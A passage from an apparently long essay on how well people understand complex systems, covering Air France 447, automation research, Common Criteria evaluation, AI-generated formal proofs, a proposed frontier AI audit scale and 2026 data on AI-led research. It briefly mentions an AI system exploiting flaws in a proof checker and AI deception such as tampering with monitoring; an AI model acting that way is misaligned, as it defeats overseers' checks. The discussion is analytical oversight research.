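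That would be a serious drawback for an AI system whose advantage lies in methods people can't follow. The reactor's operators could at least check their instruments against the laws of physics, since at a given pressure water boils at the same temperature whatever has broken. Someone supervising an AI system can test its answers where there is an independent way to check them, but has no comparable laws to check its reasoning against.

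## Air France 447 and the three levels of situation awareness

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. After losing their speed readings, the crew had less than four and a half minutes to make sense of the situation. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours, and their gauges showed pressure and temperature correctly. Searchers recovered the flight recorders 23 months after the crash, and French investigators used them to reconstruct what the crew did. Much of it fits what human-factors researchers call a loss of situation awareness.

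### From the autopilot to the sea

An airliner's computers calculate its speed partly from Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked Flight 447's probes, and the speed readings began to disagree. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The captain was resting, and the younger of the two co-pilots took the controls.

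The flight computers also switched to a reduced set of control rules called alternate law, under which they no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too large. The smooth flow over the wing then breaks up, and the wing loses lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to end the stall.

The younger co-pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. His colleague said "we've lost the speeds", read out some of the messages on the screen, noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The younger co-pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. A stall warning had sounded briefly twice at the start, and 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, it began to sound continuously. The younger co-pilot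 applied full thrust and raised the nose again. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then started to fall.

When the captain came back, a little over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. At about that moment the stall warning stopped after sounding for 54 seconds. The warning depends on the measured angle of attack, which the computers reject as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by wrongly raising the nose, which stopped the warning. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall.

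### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) describes how people keep track of a changing situation and how limited attention and working memory hinder them. It defines three levels of situation awareness. At level 1, a person perceives what is happening, for example that the altimeter reading is rising. At level 2, they comprehend what this means for their goals, in this case that the aircraft is trading speed for height. At level 3, they project what will happen next, which is that the aircraft will soon be too slow to stay up. People need not go through the levels in order. Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* points out that someone who understands the situation is better off than someone who reads the data without knowing what they mean.

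Endsley also listed the errors possible at each level, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces the list. Level 1 errors include missing data and failing to notice available data. At level 2, a person may lack a mental model, use the wrong one or rely too much on default values. At level 3, the person may assume that a present trend will continue. The lapses on flight 447 can be sorted by level, though several could fit more than one.

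| Lapse | Likely level | What the record does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| The crew had no reliable speed readings for up to a minute | Perception: the data were missing | Whether they knew how many speed sources they had lost |
| Nobody used the procedure for unreliable speed | Comprehension | Whether they misunderstood the failure or had not practised linking it to the procedure |
| The climb continued after a warning from the other co-pilot | Possibly none: the pilot agreed to descend | Whether he misjudged his inputs or was following a misleading display |
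| The aircraft climbed higher than it could stay | Projection | How far he intended the climb |
| Nobody responded correctly to the stall warning | Perception or comprehension | Whether they heard it |
| The younger co-pilot reduced thrust and tried to use the speedbrakes | Comprehension: he apparently thought the aircraft was too fast | Why he had earlier applied full thrust, which fits a stall better |
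| The captain did not recognise the stall | Comprehension | How much he could have worked out, having missed the climb |

The stall warning is the hardest to classify. An alarm signalling that the aircraft had left its chosen altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The investigators could not rule out that the crew failed to pick out the stall warning, which would be a failure of perception. But the pilots may have heard it and disbelieved it. The two brief stall warnings at the start could have seemed false, and crews in earlier incidents had often doubted such warnings. The younger co-pilot may also have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall, which was true only while the automatic protections worked. The pilots' silence about the warning on the voice recording fits either explanation. A light beside the speed display would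 help a pilot who had missed the sound, but a pilot who distrusted it would need training.

### Knowledge that did not reach the moment

About ten minutes before the autopilot disconnected, the younger co-pilot told the other two that they could not climb much for the moment, because the outside air was not cooling as forecast. The display showed a maximum recommended altitude of about 37,500 feet. He then took the aircraft above it. Like Duncan, who could have worked out the load on the hotel's walkways, he had knowledge that he apparently did not apply when it mattered.

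Endsley's theory distinguishes a mental model of the aircraft from situation awareness. The mental model covers how the aircraft behaves in general and lasts for years, while situation awareness covers what this aircraft is doing now and goes out of date within seconds. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, likewise separates what people hold in long-term memory from what they hold in working memory.

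People need the lasting model to gain awareness beyond the first level. A pilot can read an altimeter with little knowledge of flight, but has to know how height and speed are related to see what a climb will cost. If thrust exactly balances drag, a climb of height *h* reduces the speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂ according to

*v*₂² = *v*₁² − 2*gh*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 35,000 feet, the aircraft's cruising speed was about 237 metres a second. Climbing 900 metres, or about 3,000 feet, would reduce this to 196, a loss of 17%. Flight 447 lost more, because the engines were giving less thrust than level flight required and drag grew as the nose rose. Its indicated speed fell from about 275 knots to 185. A pilot does not need to do the sum, but someone with a rough sense of it would know that a steep climb at that height cannot last. The investigators thought that such an understanding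 could have considerably helped the crew to see what was coming.

Someone with a good model of a system can also work out what a missing instrument would have shown. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. In the last recorded second, the aircraft was moving forward over the ground at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute, both about 55 metres a second. Its path therefore sloped down at about 45 degrees while its nose pointed 16 degrees up, so the angle of attack, ignoring the wind, was about 61 degrees. The continuous stall warning had started at about 6 degrees. The same kind of knowledge-based reasoning could have revealed the leak at Three Mile Island, but the Air France pilots had far less time for it, and the investigators doubted that even an exceptional crew could have recovered once the fall was established.

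Choosing the right model also depends on knowing the present state. "The aircraft won't let me stall it" was a sound rule in normal law. After the switch to alternate law, only a pilot who had noticed the change and understood it would know to drop the rule. The younger co-pilot may not have grasped what "alternate law" implied, even though his colleague read the words aloud.

Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, give a possible earlier example of such confusion. The crew of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted a slope of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree slope is a descent of less than 900 feet a minute. A pilot who fully understood both settings could still make this mistake by not noticing which one was active.

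### Stopping the simulator to ask

Investigators cannot directly observe what a crew understood before a crash, but researchers can question operators during a simulation. Endsley introduced the standard method in *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the displays. The operator answers questions about the situation, and the experimenter compares the answers with the state of the simulation. The simulation then resumes, and the experimenter repeats the procedure at other moments.

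If a simulated version of flight 447 were frozen 30 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the questions might be:

- Is the aircraft climbing or descending? (Level 1)
- Would the computers now prevent a stall? (Level 2)
- If you hold the nose where it is, will you have enough speed in 30 seconds? (Level 3)

A person could answer the first question correctly and fail the other two. The older co-pilot would probably have got the first right, since he said the instruments showed a climb.

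People questioned after a run tend to give tidied-up accounts, while people questioned during it may start looking at whatever the questions are about. Freezing the run lets researchers question people while their memory is fresh, but it interrupts the task and may still teach them what to watch for. Varying the questions and the timing reduces that risk. The method also misses information that people had no reason to memorise because they could look it up at a glance. Simpler methods ask people to rate their own awareness, but a pilot who is confidently wrong would give a high rating.

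### When the automation hands over

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested whether people lose awareness of a situation when they let a machine make the decisions. Participants did a car-navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. The system either gave no help, advised them, acted with their consent, acted unless they objected, or made every decision itself. Then the system failed, and they had to continue without it.

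Participants who had relied on the system took longer to make decisions after it failed, and the slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. They perceived the basic information about as well as those who had worked by hand, but comprehended less of what it meant for their route. The effect was strongest under full automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working something out to passively watching a machine do it. This explanation is more specific than inattention, and it suggests that telling people to watch the screen more carefully would do little good.

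But a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), used a different control task and found that more automation tended to go with better awareness, although people also reported a heavier workload. The analysis of 18 studies that gave the lumberjack effect its name includes both experiments.

For each study, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automation and calculated how closely this order matched the order of the results. A score of +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 that it worsened with every increase. The averages across the studies were:

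| Result | Studies that measured it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The finding for awareness is the weakest of the three. Five studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The scores also measure only how consistently results moved in one direction, not how far, so a takeover that took two seconds longer could count as much as one that took a minute longer.

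Six studies compared automation that helps people assess a situation with automation that also chooses the action. They showed a sharper pattern, with a score of −0.90 for taking over. Not all six measured takeovers, so the figure rests on very little data, but it fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation that someone who still has to choose an action has a reason to work out what the readings mean.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who found that nuclear crews did not do worse with more automation, doubt that experiments like these can predict what people will do in a complex plant. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on driving as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and others did not.

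Flight 447 differed from these experiments in three ways. The co-pilots had discussed the turbulence, slowed down and changed course to avoid bad weather, so they were fairly aware of their situation before the autopilot disconnected. People in an experiment also usually know what has failed, but this crew received no message that the speed readings disagreed, even though the aircraft's computers had detected it. The screens listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Finally, some of the automation kept working. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. When the stall warning began to sound continuously, the bars were showing that the pilot should raise the nose.

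### A cause or another name for the mistake?

Saying that the crew lost situation awareness may not explain the crash. In *Situation awareness* (1995), the psychologist John Flach warned that such explanations can be circular. An investigator infers that a pilot lost awareness from the pilot's wrong action, then explains the action by the loss of awareness. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel similarly argued that several popular human-factors terms replace one broad label with another without breaking it down into anything more basic, which makes the resulting explanations nearly impossible to refute.

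The practice they criticise is common. US investigators used the term to help explain why an airline crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, in an accident that killed 49 people. The term has also been used in court, and critics say it helped send one operator to prison for failing in a duty to stay aware. Dekker objects that an investigator who knows the outcome can always find something important that the crew did not notice.

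In 2015 Endsley replied that the published criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings. For example, she said the model isn't a one-way sequence, because people act on their surroundings and then take in new information. She also rejected a rival view on which awareness can belong to a whole system of people and equipment. On that view, flight 447 as a system had detected the faulty speeds. Endsley answered that data on a display or in a computer are nobody's awareness until a person takes them in. Her distinction is useful here because a designer would need to close the gap between what the computers had detected and what the pilots knew.

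To answer the charge of circularity, researchers have to measure awareness separately from performance. If they freeze a simulation before anything goes wrong, question the participants, and find that the answers predict who will cope badly, then awareness is more than a new name for coping badly. Endsley's count of errors in aircraft accidents also suggests that the two are distinct, because in about 27% of cases the crew had made a poor decision although their awareness seemed adequate. However, that count relied on judgements made after the event. The analysis of 18 studies has a related weakness. Besides direct questions, it accepted certain errors, such as following bad advice from the automation, as signs of poor awareness, so it partly measured awareness by the mistakes that a lack of awareness was supposed to explain.

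No one could freeze flight 447 and question the crew, so "loss of situation awareness" adds little to an account of why it crashed. The French investigators gave a better explanation because they identified things that people could change, as Woodward's theory requires. The co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning, and they had no display of the angle of attack. In similar incidents, other crews had also failed to carry out the emergency actions for unreliable speed readings, which suggests that these particular men were not the main problem. Investigators can still use the three levels to find such causes, by asking separately whether the crew could have heard the warning, believed it and known what would follow.

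### Aware of everything except the reasons

A pilot could do well at all three levels without knowing why the designers made the aircraft as they did. Suppose the captain had noticed the stall warning stop, understood that the aircraft was still stalled but too slow for the sensors, and foreseen that lowering the nose would bring the warning back. He would have needed to know how the warning works, but not why the designers had the computers reject the angle of attack below 60 knots. They presumably did so because the sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow, are unreliable in slow air.

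The reason for the rule matters to anyone who wants to change it. The investigators suggested that a warning that never switches off might be better in some conditions. But an engineer who simply deleted the 60-knot limit could cause false stall warnings while pilots taxi or begin a take-off, which would give them more grounds for ignoring a real one.

In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while losing speed has to pull the stick further and further back, and so can feel a stall approaching. The A330 in alternate law does not provide this cue. The certification authorities had accepted its absence because the automatic protections normally make it unnecessary, but flight 447 had lost those protections. A pilot can compensate by watching other signs without knowing why the authorities allowed the design. A regulator deciding whether to allow it again would have to know that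 one failure can remove the protections that justified leaving out the cue.

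## How deeply a security evaluator must understand a product: the Common Criteria

Like the authorities that certified the A330, security evaluators judge products that other people designed, such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. Buyers can seldom evaluate these products themselves, since few have the expertise and few vendors would show them the code. The Common Criteria, an international standard, sets out how independent evaluators should examine a product and defines seven levels of depth for the examination.

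The standard replaced two older schemes, according to *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). They were the US Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, and the European Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria. An Orange Book class such as C2 fixed both the security features a system needed and the scrutiny it had to pass. The European criteria graded the two separately, so Windows NT was rated E3 for scrutiny and F-C2 for features.

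The Common Criteria separates what a product must do from how thoroughly that is checked. A document called the security target lists what the product must do and under what conditions. It often follows a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one type of product. The assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, grades how much evidence and how deep an examination support the claim that the product meets its target.

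### What the evaluator sees at each level

Common Criteria (2022), the current major revision, groups the developer's design evidence into families with codes such as ADV_FSP. The table shows five of these families. A semi-formal description uses a restricted language with fixed meanings, and a formal one uses mathematics.

| Level | Interfaces (ADV_FSP) | Design (ADV_TDS) | Source code (ADV_IMP) | Internal structure (ADV_INT) | Formal model of security policy (ADV_SPM) |
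|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Basic description | None | None | None | None |
| EAL2, structurally tested | Details of those that enforce security | Basic, by subsystem | None | None | None |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | As EAL2, with a summary of the rest | Fuller, by subsystem | None | None | None |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete | By module | All security functions, with a sample traced to the design | None | None |
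| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Complete and semi-formal | By module, semi-formal | As EAL4 | Well structured | None |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | As EAL5 | Complete and semi-formal | All of it traced to the design | As simple as possible | Required |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | As EAL6, plus a formal specification | As EAL6, plus a formal high-level design | As EAL6 | As EAL6 | Required |

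A hypothetical product is supposed to lock an account after five wrong passwords. At EAL1, the evaluator reads the user guide and the interface description, looks for publicly known weaknesses, and enters wrong passwords to see whether the account locks. The developer doesn't have to help. At EAL2 and EAL3, the evaluator learns that one subsystem compares passwords and another counts failures, and repeats some of the developer's own tests.

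At EAL4 the evaluator can look at the code and might find that the counter is stored in memory that clears when the power fails. An attacker could then get five more guesses by cutting the power. At EAL6 somebody has to state the policy mathematically, for instance that no sequence of events allows a sixth guess, and may think of the power cut while deciding what counts as an event. At EAL7 the evaluator also repeats all the developer's tests.

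Evaluators also attack the product. They imitate an attacker with basic means at EAL2 and EAL3, a slightly stronger one at EAL4, a moderately capable one at EAL5, and a highly capable one at EAL6 and EAL7.

The lowest level therefore mostly concerns what a product does, and the higher levels increasingly concern how it works. Design rationale gets less attention. At EAL1 the security target may simply list requirements, while from EAL2 it must derive them from threats and policies. An evaluator can learn from that derivation why the product locks accounts, but not why it does so after five attempts rather than ten, or why the developer put the counter where it is. The levels cover safe change even less, because the standard treats maintaining a product's assurance during use separately from the original evaluation.

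The column on internal structure is unusual because it restricts the product itself. From EAL5 the developer must structure the security functions so that somebody else can analyse them, and at EAL6 the design must be modular, layered and simple. Thompson's evolved circuit would fail these requirements however well it told the two tones apart. Bainbridge's proposal that computers should decide by methods their supervisors can follow is similar, though she had in mind operators who must check decisions as they happen.

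### A small kernel and a large operating system

In November 2008, Green Hills Software (2008) announced that its operating system INTEGRITY-178B had achieved "EAL6+", the highest level for any operating system, and called the product the only secure one. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), from the US certification scheme, found that the product technically satisfied no assurance level. It had instead reached "High Robustness", a class defined in a US government protection profile for this type of product, with its own mix of requirements. Some of these were stricter than those of EAL6. For example, the evaluators had to repeat all the developer's tests, which the standard otherwise requires only at EAL7.

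INTEGRITY-178B is a separation kernel, which divides a computer into partitions that can communicate only in ways a system architect has allowed. It has no file system or user logins. The certificate covered one version on one type of circuit board. The developer's automated tests recorded which code they reached, so the developer could make sure they exercised every instruction and branch. The evaluators ran all these tests and read the test code, but added few tests of their own, mostly for the configuration tools, where an architect could easily make a mistake. The US National Security Agency then attacked the kernel, partly with tools it had built itself, and concluded that the kernel could resist a highly capable attacker.

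The evaluators knew things about the kernel that its buyers did not. Two partitions that are forbidden to communicate might still do so through a covert channel, for example if one signals to the other by varying its use of a shared resource. The kernel can remove most such channels and slow the rest to any desired rate, with some loss of performance. But a customer who needs a particular limit has to know how the settings affect the rate. Green Hills had worked out most of this in an analysis for the evaluators. It didn't normally give customers that analysis, though it was willing to help them under contract. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, because it exists in writing but the people who need it don't have it.

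Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in October 2002, after Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on the certification. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists the three editions the certificate covered, each with Service Pack 3 and one further fix. According to the standard, EAL4 is about the highest level most developers can afford for a product they didn't design for evaluation. A general-purpose system also has far more features for evaluators to examine than a separation kernel does.

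The two products also faced different requirements. Windows met a profile meant for a well-managed community of non-hostile users, where the threats are accidents and casual attempts to break in. So the certificates differ by more than the gap between 4 and "6+".

### Is it a measure of security?

Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* translated the Windows profile into plainer advice: don't connect the computer to the Internet, don't use email, and don't install software unless you completely trust its maker. Shapiro, who was then building a rival operating system at Johns Hopkins University, argued that nobody can learn anything useful from a level without knowing the requirements behind it. If a customer needs a program that paints the screen black, a vendor could write one that very reliably paints it red and have it certified at EAL4. In his view, Microsoft had paid for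 reasonably strong confidence that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements.

Shapiro also overstated his case when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. In a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, Jim Hughes (2002) quoted the standard's wording for EAL4, which included analysis of "a subset of the implementation". An evaluator who reads a sample of the code may still miss a great deal. In the same discussion, Shapiro (*Windows 2000 declared secure*, 2002) complained that the standard's community had allowed "grade inflation" in its descriptions, modestly exaggerating what each level achieves so that vendors would not think assurance impossibly difficult.

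Replying to Shapiro's article in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) objected that people often overstate what a level implies about a product's security. This is close to the standard's own defence, which is that the levels are a scale that balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of getting it, while the security target specifies what the product should do. Assurance is separate from safety, since a thorough inspection of the Hyatt Regency's walkways would have given strong assurance that they were unsafe. Shapiro accepted that levels can be used to compare two products evaluated against the same profile.

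I think the standard deserves somewhat more credit than Shapiro gave it. A product that passes at EAL4 has withstood people trying to break it with limited means, under the conditions in its security target, and one that passes at EAL6 has a structure that others can analyse. These are facts about the product, but a buyer who sees only the number can't tell which conditions applied, and vendors have every reason to advertise the number.

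The 2022 revision made the single number less central. It moved the seven levels into a new part of the standard, where they are one family of ready-made packages among several. It also introduced "exact conformance", under which evaluators may not go beyond what a protection profile requires, so a vendor who claims it can't add requirements to a level and advertise a plus sign. The revision also introduced tailored instructions for testing individual security functions. The older version is being phased out. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) gives the end of 2026 as the last date for starting exact-conformance evaluations under it, and June 2024 for all others. The levels remain, and the 2026 edition catalogued in iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026) still runs from EAL1 to EAL7.

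The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and is based on the Common Criteria. It grades certificates "substantial" or "high" according to how strong an attacker the evaluators imitated. The search for weaknesses required at EAL2 and EAL3 leads to "substantial", and the more demanding searches required from EAL4 upwards lead to "high". Evaluators need the module design and source code for these more demanding searches, so the grade still depends partly on how deeply they understand the product.

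### Proofs that nobody has to read

At EAL7, people use mathematics to support their examination. A machine-checked proof might replace much of that examination. A small program called a proof checker confirms every step of such a proof, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it is valid.

Until recently, the effort required limited formal verification to small systems. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 435 lines of code per person-year.

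Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that its AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, at 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) or a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

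The libraries already had test programs that feed them large numbers of varied inputs to see whether they crash. Testing of this kind can't cover everything, since an input of only four bytes has about 4.3 billion possible values. The proofs cover every input up to a limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the result, which has roughly this form:

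for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, running *P* on *x* in the environment *M* ends normally.

Here *P* is one of 239 compiled test programs, each of which calls some of a library's functions. *M* is a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. "Ends normally" means ending without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check that a programmer wrote into the code.

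Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have such a proof than a human review of AI-written code. He argues that it doesn't matter if the AI system writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the system has to try again. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, also thinks AI agents have made proof more necessary, because the agents leave "a hole in our understanding" of the programs they write.

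The proof closes only part of that gap. Someone who relies on the result above still has to know what "ends normally" includes, whether their product uses the library the way *P* does, and whether *M* matches their real computer. Keles points out that no proof checker can settle such questions, and that a mistake in the definitions or the model can make the whole proof worthless. The original seL4 proof required users to trust the compiler. This one doesn't, because Claude worked on compiled code, but users still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, as well as the proof checker. Keles notes that when people discuss new proofs, they now consider the possibility that an AI system exploited a flaw in the checker. Kleppmann considers that nearly impossible, since checkers are small and themselves verified.

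The library program shows how a correct proof can leave a mistake in place. A proof that the program never crashes would be compatible with any fines whatever. A stronger proof could show that the fine *F* in dollars for a book *d* days late is

*F*(*d*) = 0 if *d* ≤ 3, and *F*(*d*) = 0.20*d* if *d* > 3.

If the library meant to charge only for the days after the grace period, the second part should be 0.20(*d* − 3). Only someone who compares the formula with the library's rules can find the error. An AI system that wrote the formula by studying the code would have copied the error.

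Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about a real case in *The proof is in the spec*. The head of Anthropic's coding tool had asked Claude to translate a software kit into formal mathematics, and got 16 proposed bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run can't establish that the code is correct, because someone still has to choose the right specification and assumptions.

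Theorem is more optimistic about how little people need to do. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, an AI system translates material from one proof language into another. People define once what makes a translation correct, and their work doesn't grow with the number of translations. This saves people work, but it depends on a test that fits every task. "Does not crash" is also such a test, which is why Claude could apply it to 123 libraries without anyone having to say what each library was for, but there is no similar test for whether a program charges the right fines.

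A proof can therefore spare people from tracing how a program achieves a stated property. It can also make changes safer, since a programmer can change the code, have an AI system repair the proof and see whether the property still holds. But the proof checks only that property. The patched version of the invented compiler would have passed such a check, because both versions gave correct results. The harm appeared only when somebody wanted to extend them.

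People also used to trust verified systems because proofs took so much work that researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile, and other experts reviewed the definitions and built on the results. Even then, Keles says, the systems had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, far more than reviewers can examine, and he wants every claim of verification to come with a list of what was proved and assumed. The security target has served much the same purpose for certified products.

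### Four levels for AI companies

An AI model doesn't fit easily into the Common Criteria, since nobody has a module design describing what its billions of parameters do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable systems.

| Level | Access | What auditors could still miss |
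|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, from the outside; a little internal information about it | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | Secret training runs; problems in anything they did not sample |
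| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, with tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 takes months and might cost a million dollars or more, and the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could cost several million a year. Brundage and colleagues call these estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that nobody could yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might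 become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

Like the Common Criteria, the AAL scale grades confidence in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. The grade depends mainly on how little the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1 auditors largely believe what they are told, and at AAL-4 they assume that a well-funded company may be trying to cheat. A Common Criteria evaluator instead imitates increasingly strong outside attackers, while working from documents that the developer supplies. In the US scheme the developer also pays the laboratory, whereas from AAL-3 up someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

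The scales also differ in what they cover. A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of one product. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company, because a company with a well-controlled public model may be running a riskier one internally. They also want findings to expire when something important changes, since new instructions or tools can alter how an AI system behaves even when the underlying model stays the same.

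The biggest difference for understanding is that the AI scale has no equivalent of the requirement for simple internal structure. An auditor at AAL-3 could inspect every number in a model and still not understand how it works, just as Jonas and Kording had complete data on a microprocessor but used methods that didn't reveal how it worked. The proposal includes research into the models' internals at that level, but the research may not succeed. The auditors also interview staff to learn how the company really makes decisions, but they don't test whether the staff understand what they are building. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that nobody does, and proposes comprehension audits to fill this gap.

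## What people still understand of AI research done by AI in 2026

Nobody tests whether an AI company's staff understand what they are building, so the evidence is indirect. Companies publish figures on how much work AI does and quote some of their employees, and a few outsiders have seen internal data. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, were giving much of the work of building new models to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves. Both companies were moving towards AI-designed AI, meaning systems whose code, training method or architecture is largely the work of other AI systems.

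### Who does the work

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's newly merged code that its model Claude wrote | Over 80% (May) | Over 90% (November) |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "led" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| Workdays of agent effort for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 (November) |

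The May figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. It counts lines added to the company's production code. Claude's share of these was in the low single digits until early 2025. The May figure probably understates what Claude wrote, because Anthropic can't trace every line and other automatic tools produced some of the rest. The November figure comes from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

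The word "led" comes from a scale of six levels, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. At the next level, "AI leads", an agent completes most of the task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic rated more than 90% of its research and development at "AI collaborates" or above, and rated none of the work it measured as fully autonomous.

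The scale measures how much people delegate, not how much they understand. Suppose two researchers each ask Claude to find out why a training run keeps crashing. One reads the summary and approves the fix, while the other repeats the decisive test and can explain the fault to a colleague. Both tasks count as AI-led on the scale.

Pistillo and colleagues also read too much into the 26% when they infer that companies are increasingly handing over decisions such as whether a model is safe to release. An agent can lead a task even if a person chose it and will judge the result. Later in the report, they acknowledge that people still set the general direction of research and make the most consequential decisions.

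OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 agent workdays as three days of research output, but agent workdays measure effort, some of which may produce nothing useful. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day checking agents would have had about 155 minutes for each agent workday in August and 84 in November.

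In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It does not do so reliably, so somebody still has to notice when an agent has failed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

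### The code

People might try to follow the code that agents write, the experiments they run, or their behaviour while they work. Someone can follow one of these without following the others, and the companies have published different evidence about each.

Code is the easiest of the three to inspect, but there is a lot of it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote about 80% or more of it. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer has to read the extra lines whether or not they are valuable.

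Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck, which suggests that people still read much of the code Claude writes. The company doesn't say what share of changes a person reads before they are merged, or how closely. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning, in a document about an earlier model, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for defects. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot website. This is good evidence for using such a reviewer, because engineers had already missed those bugs. However, it would have missed the other two thirds, and Anthropic does not report its false alarm rate. Such a reviewer can make code safer without anyone understanding the code better.

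Many of the company's employees also thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025, and about equal by May 2026, when judged by whether another engineer could understand it and build on it, though not all agreed. A highlighted sentence in the same document states this parity as fact, but it rests on staff opinion. Even if that opinion is right, clear code doesn't show that engineers understand it, because they can merge it without reading it.

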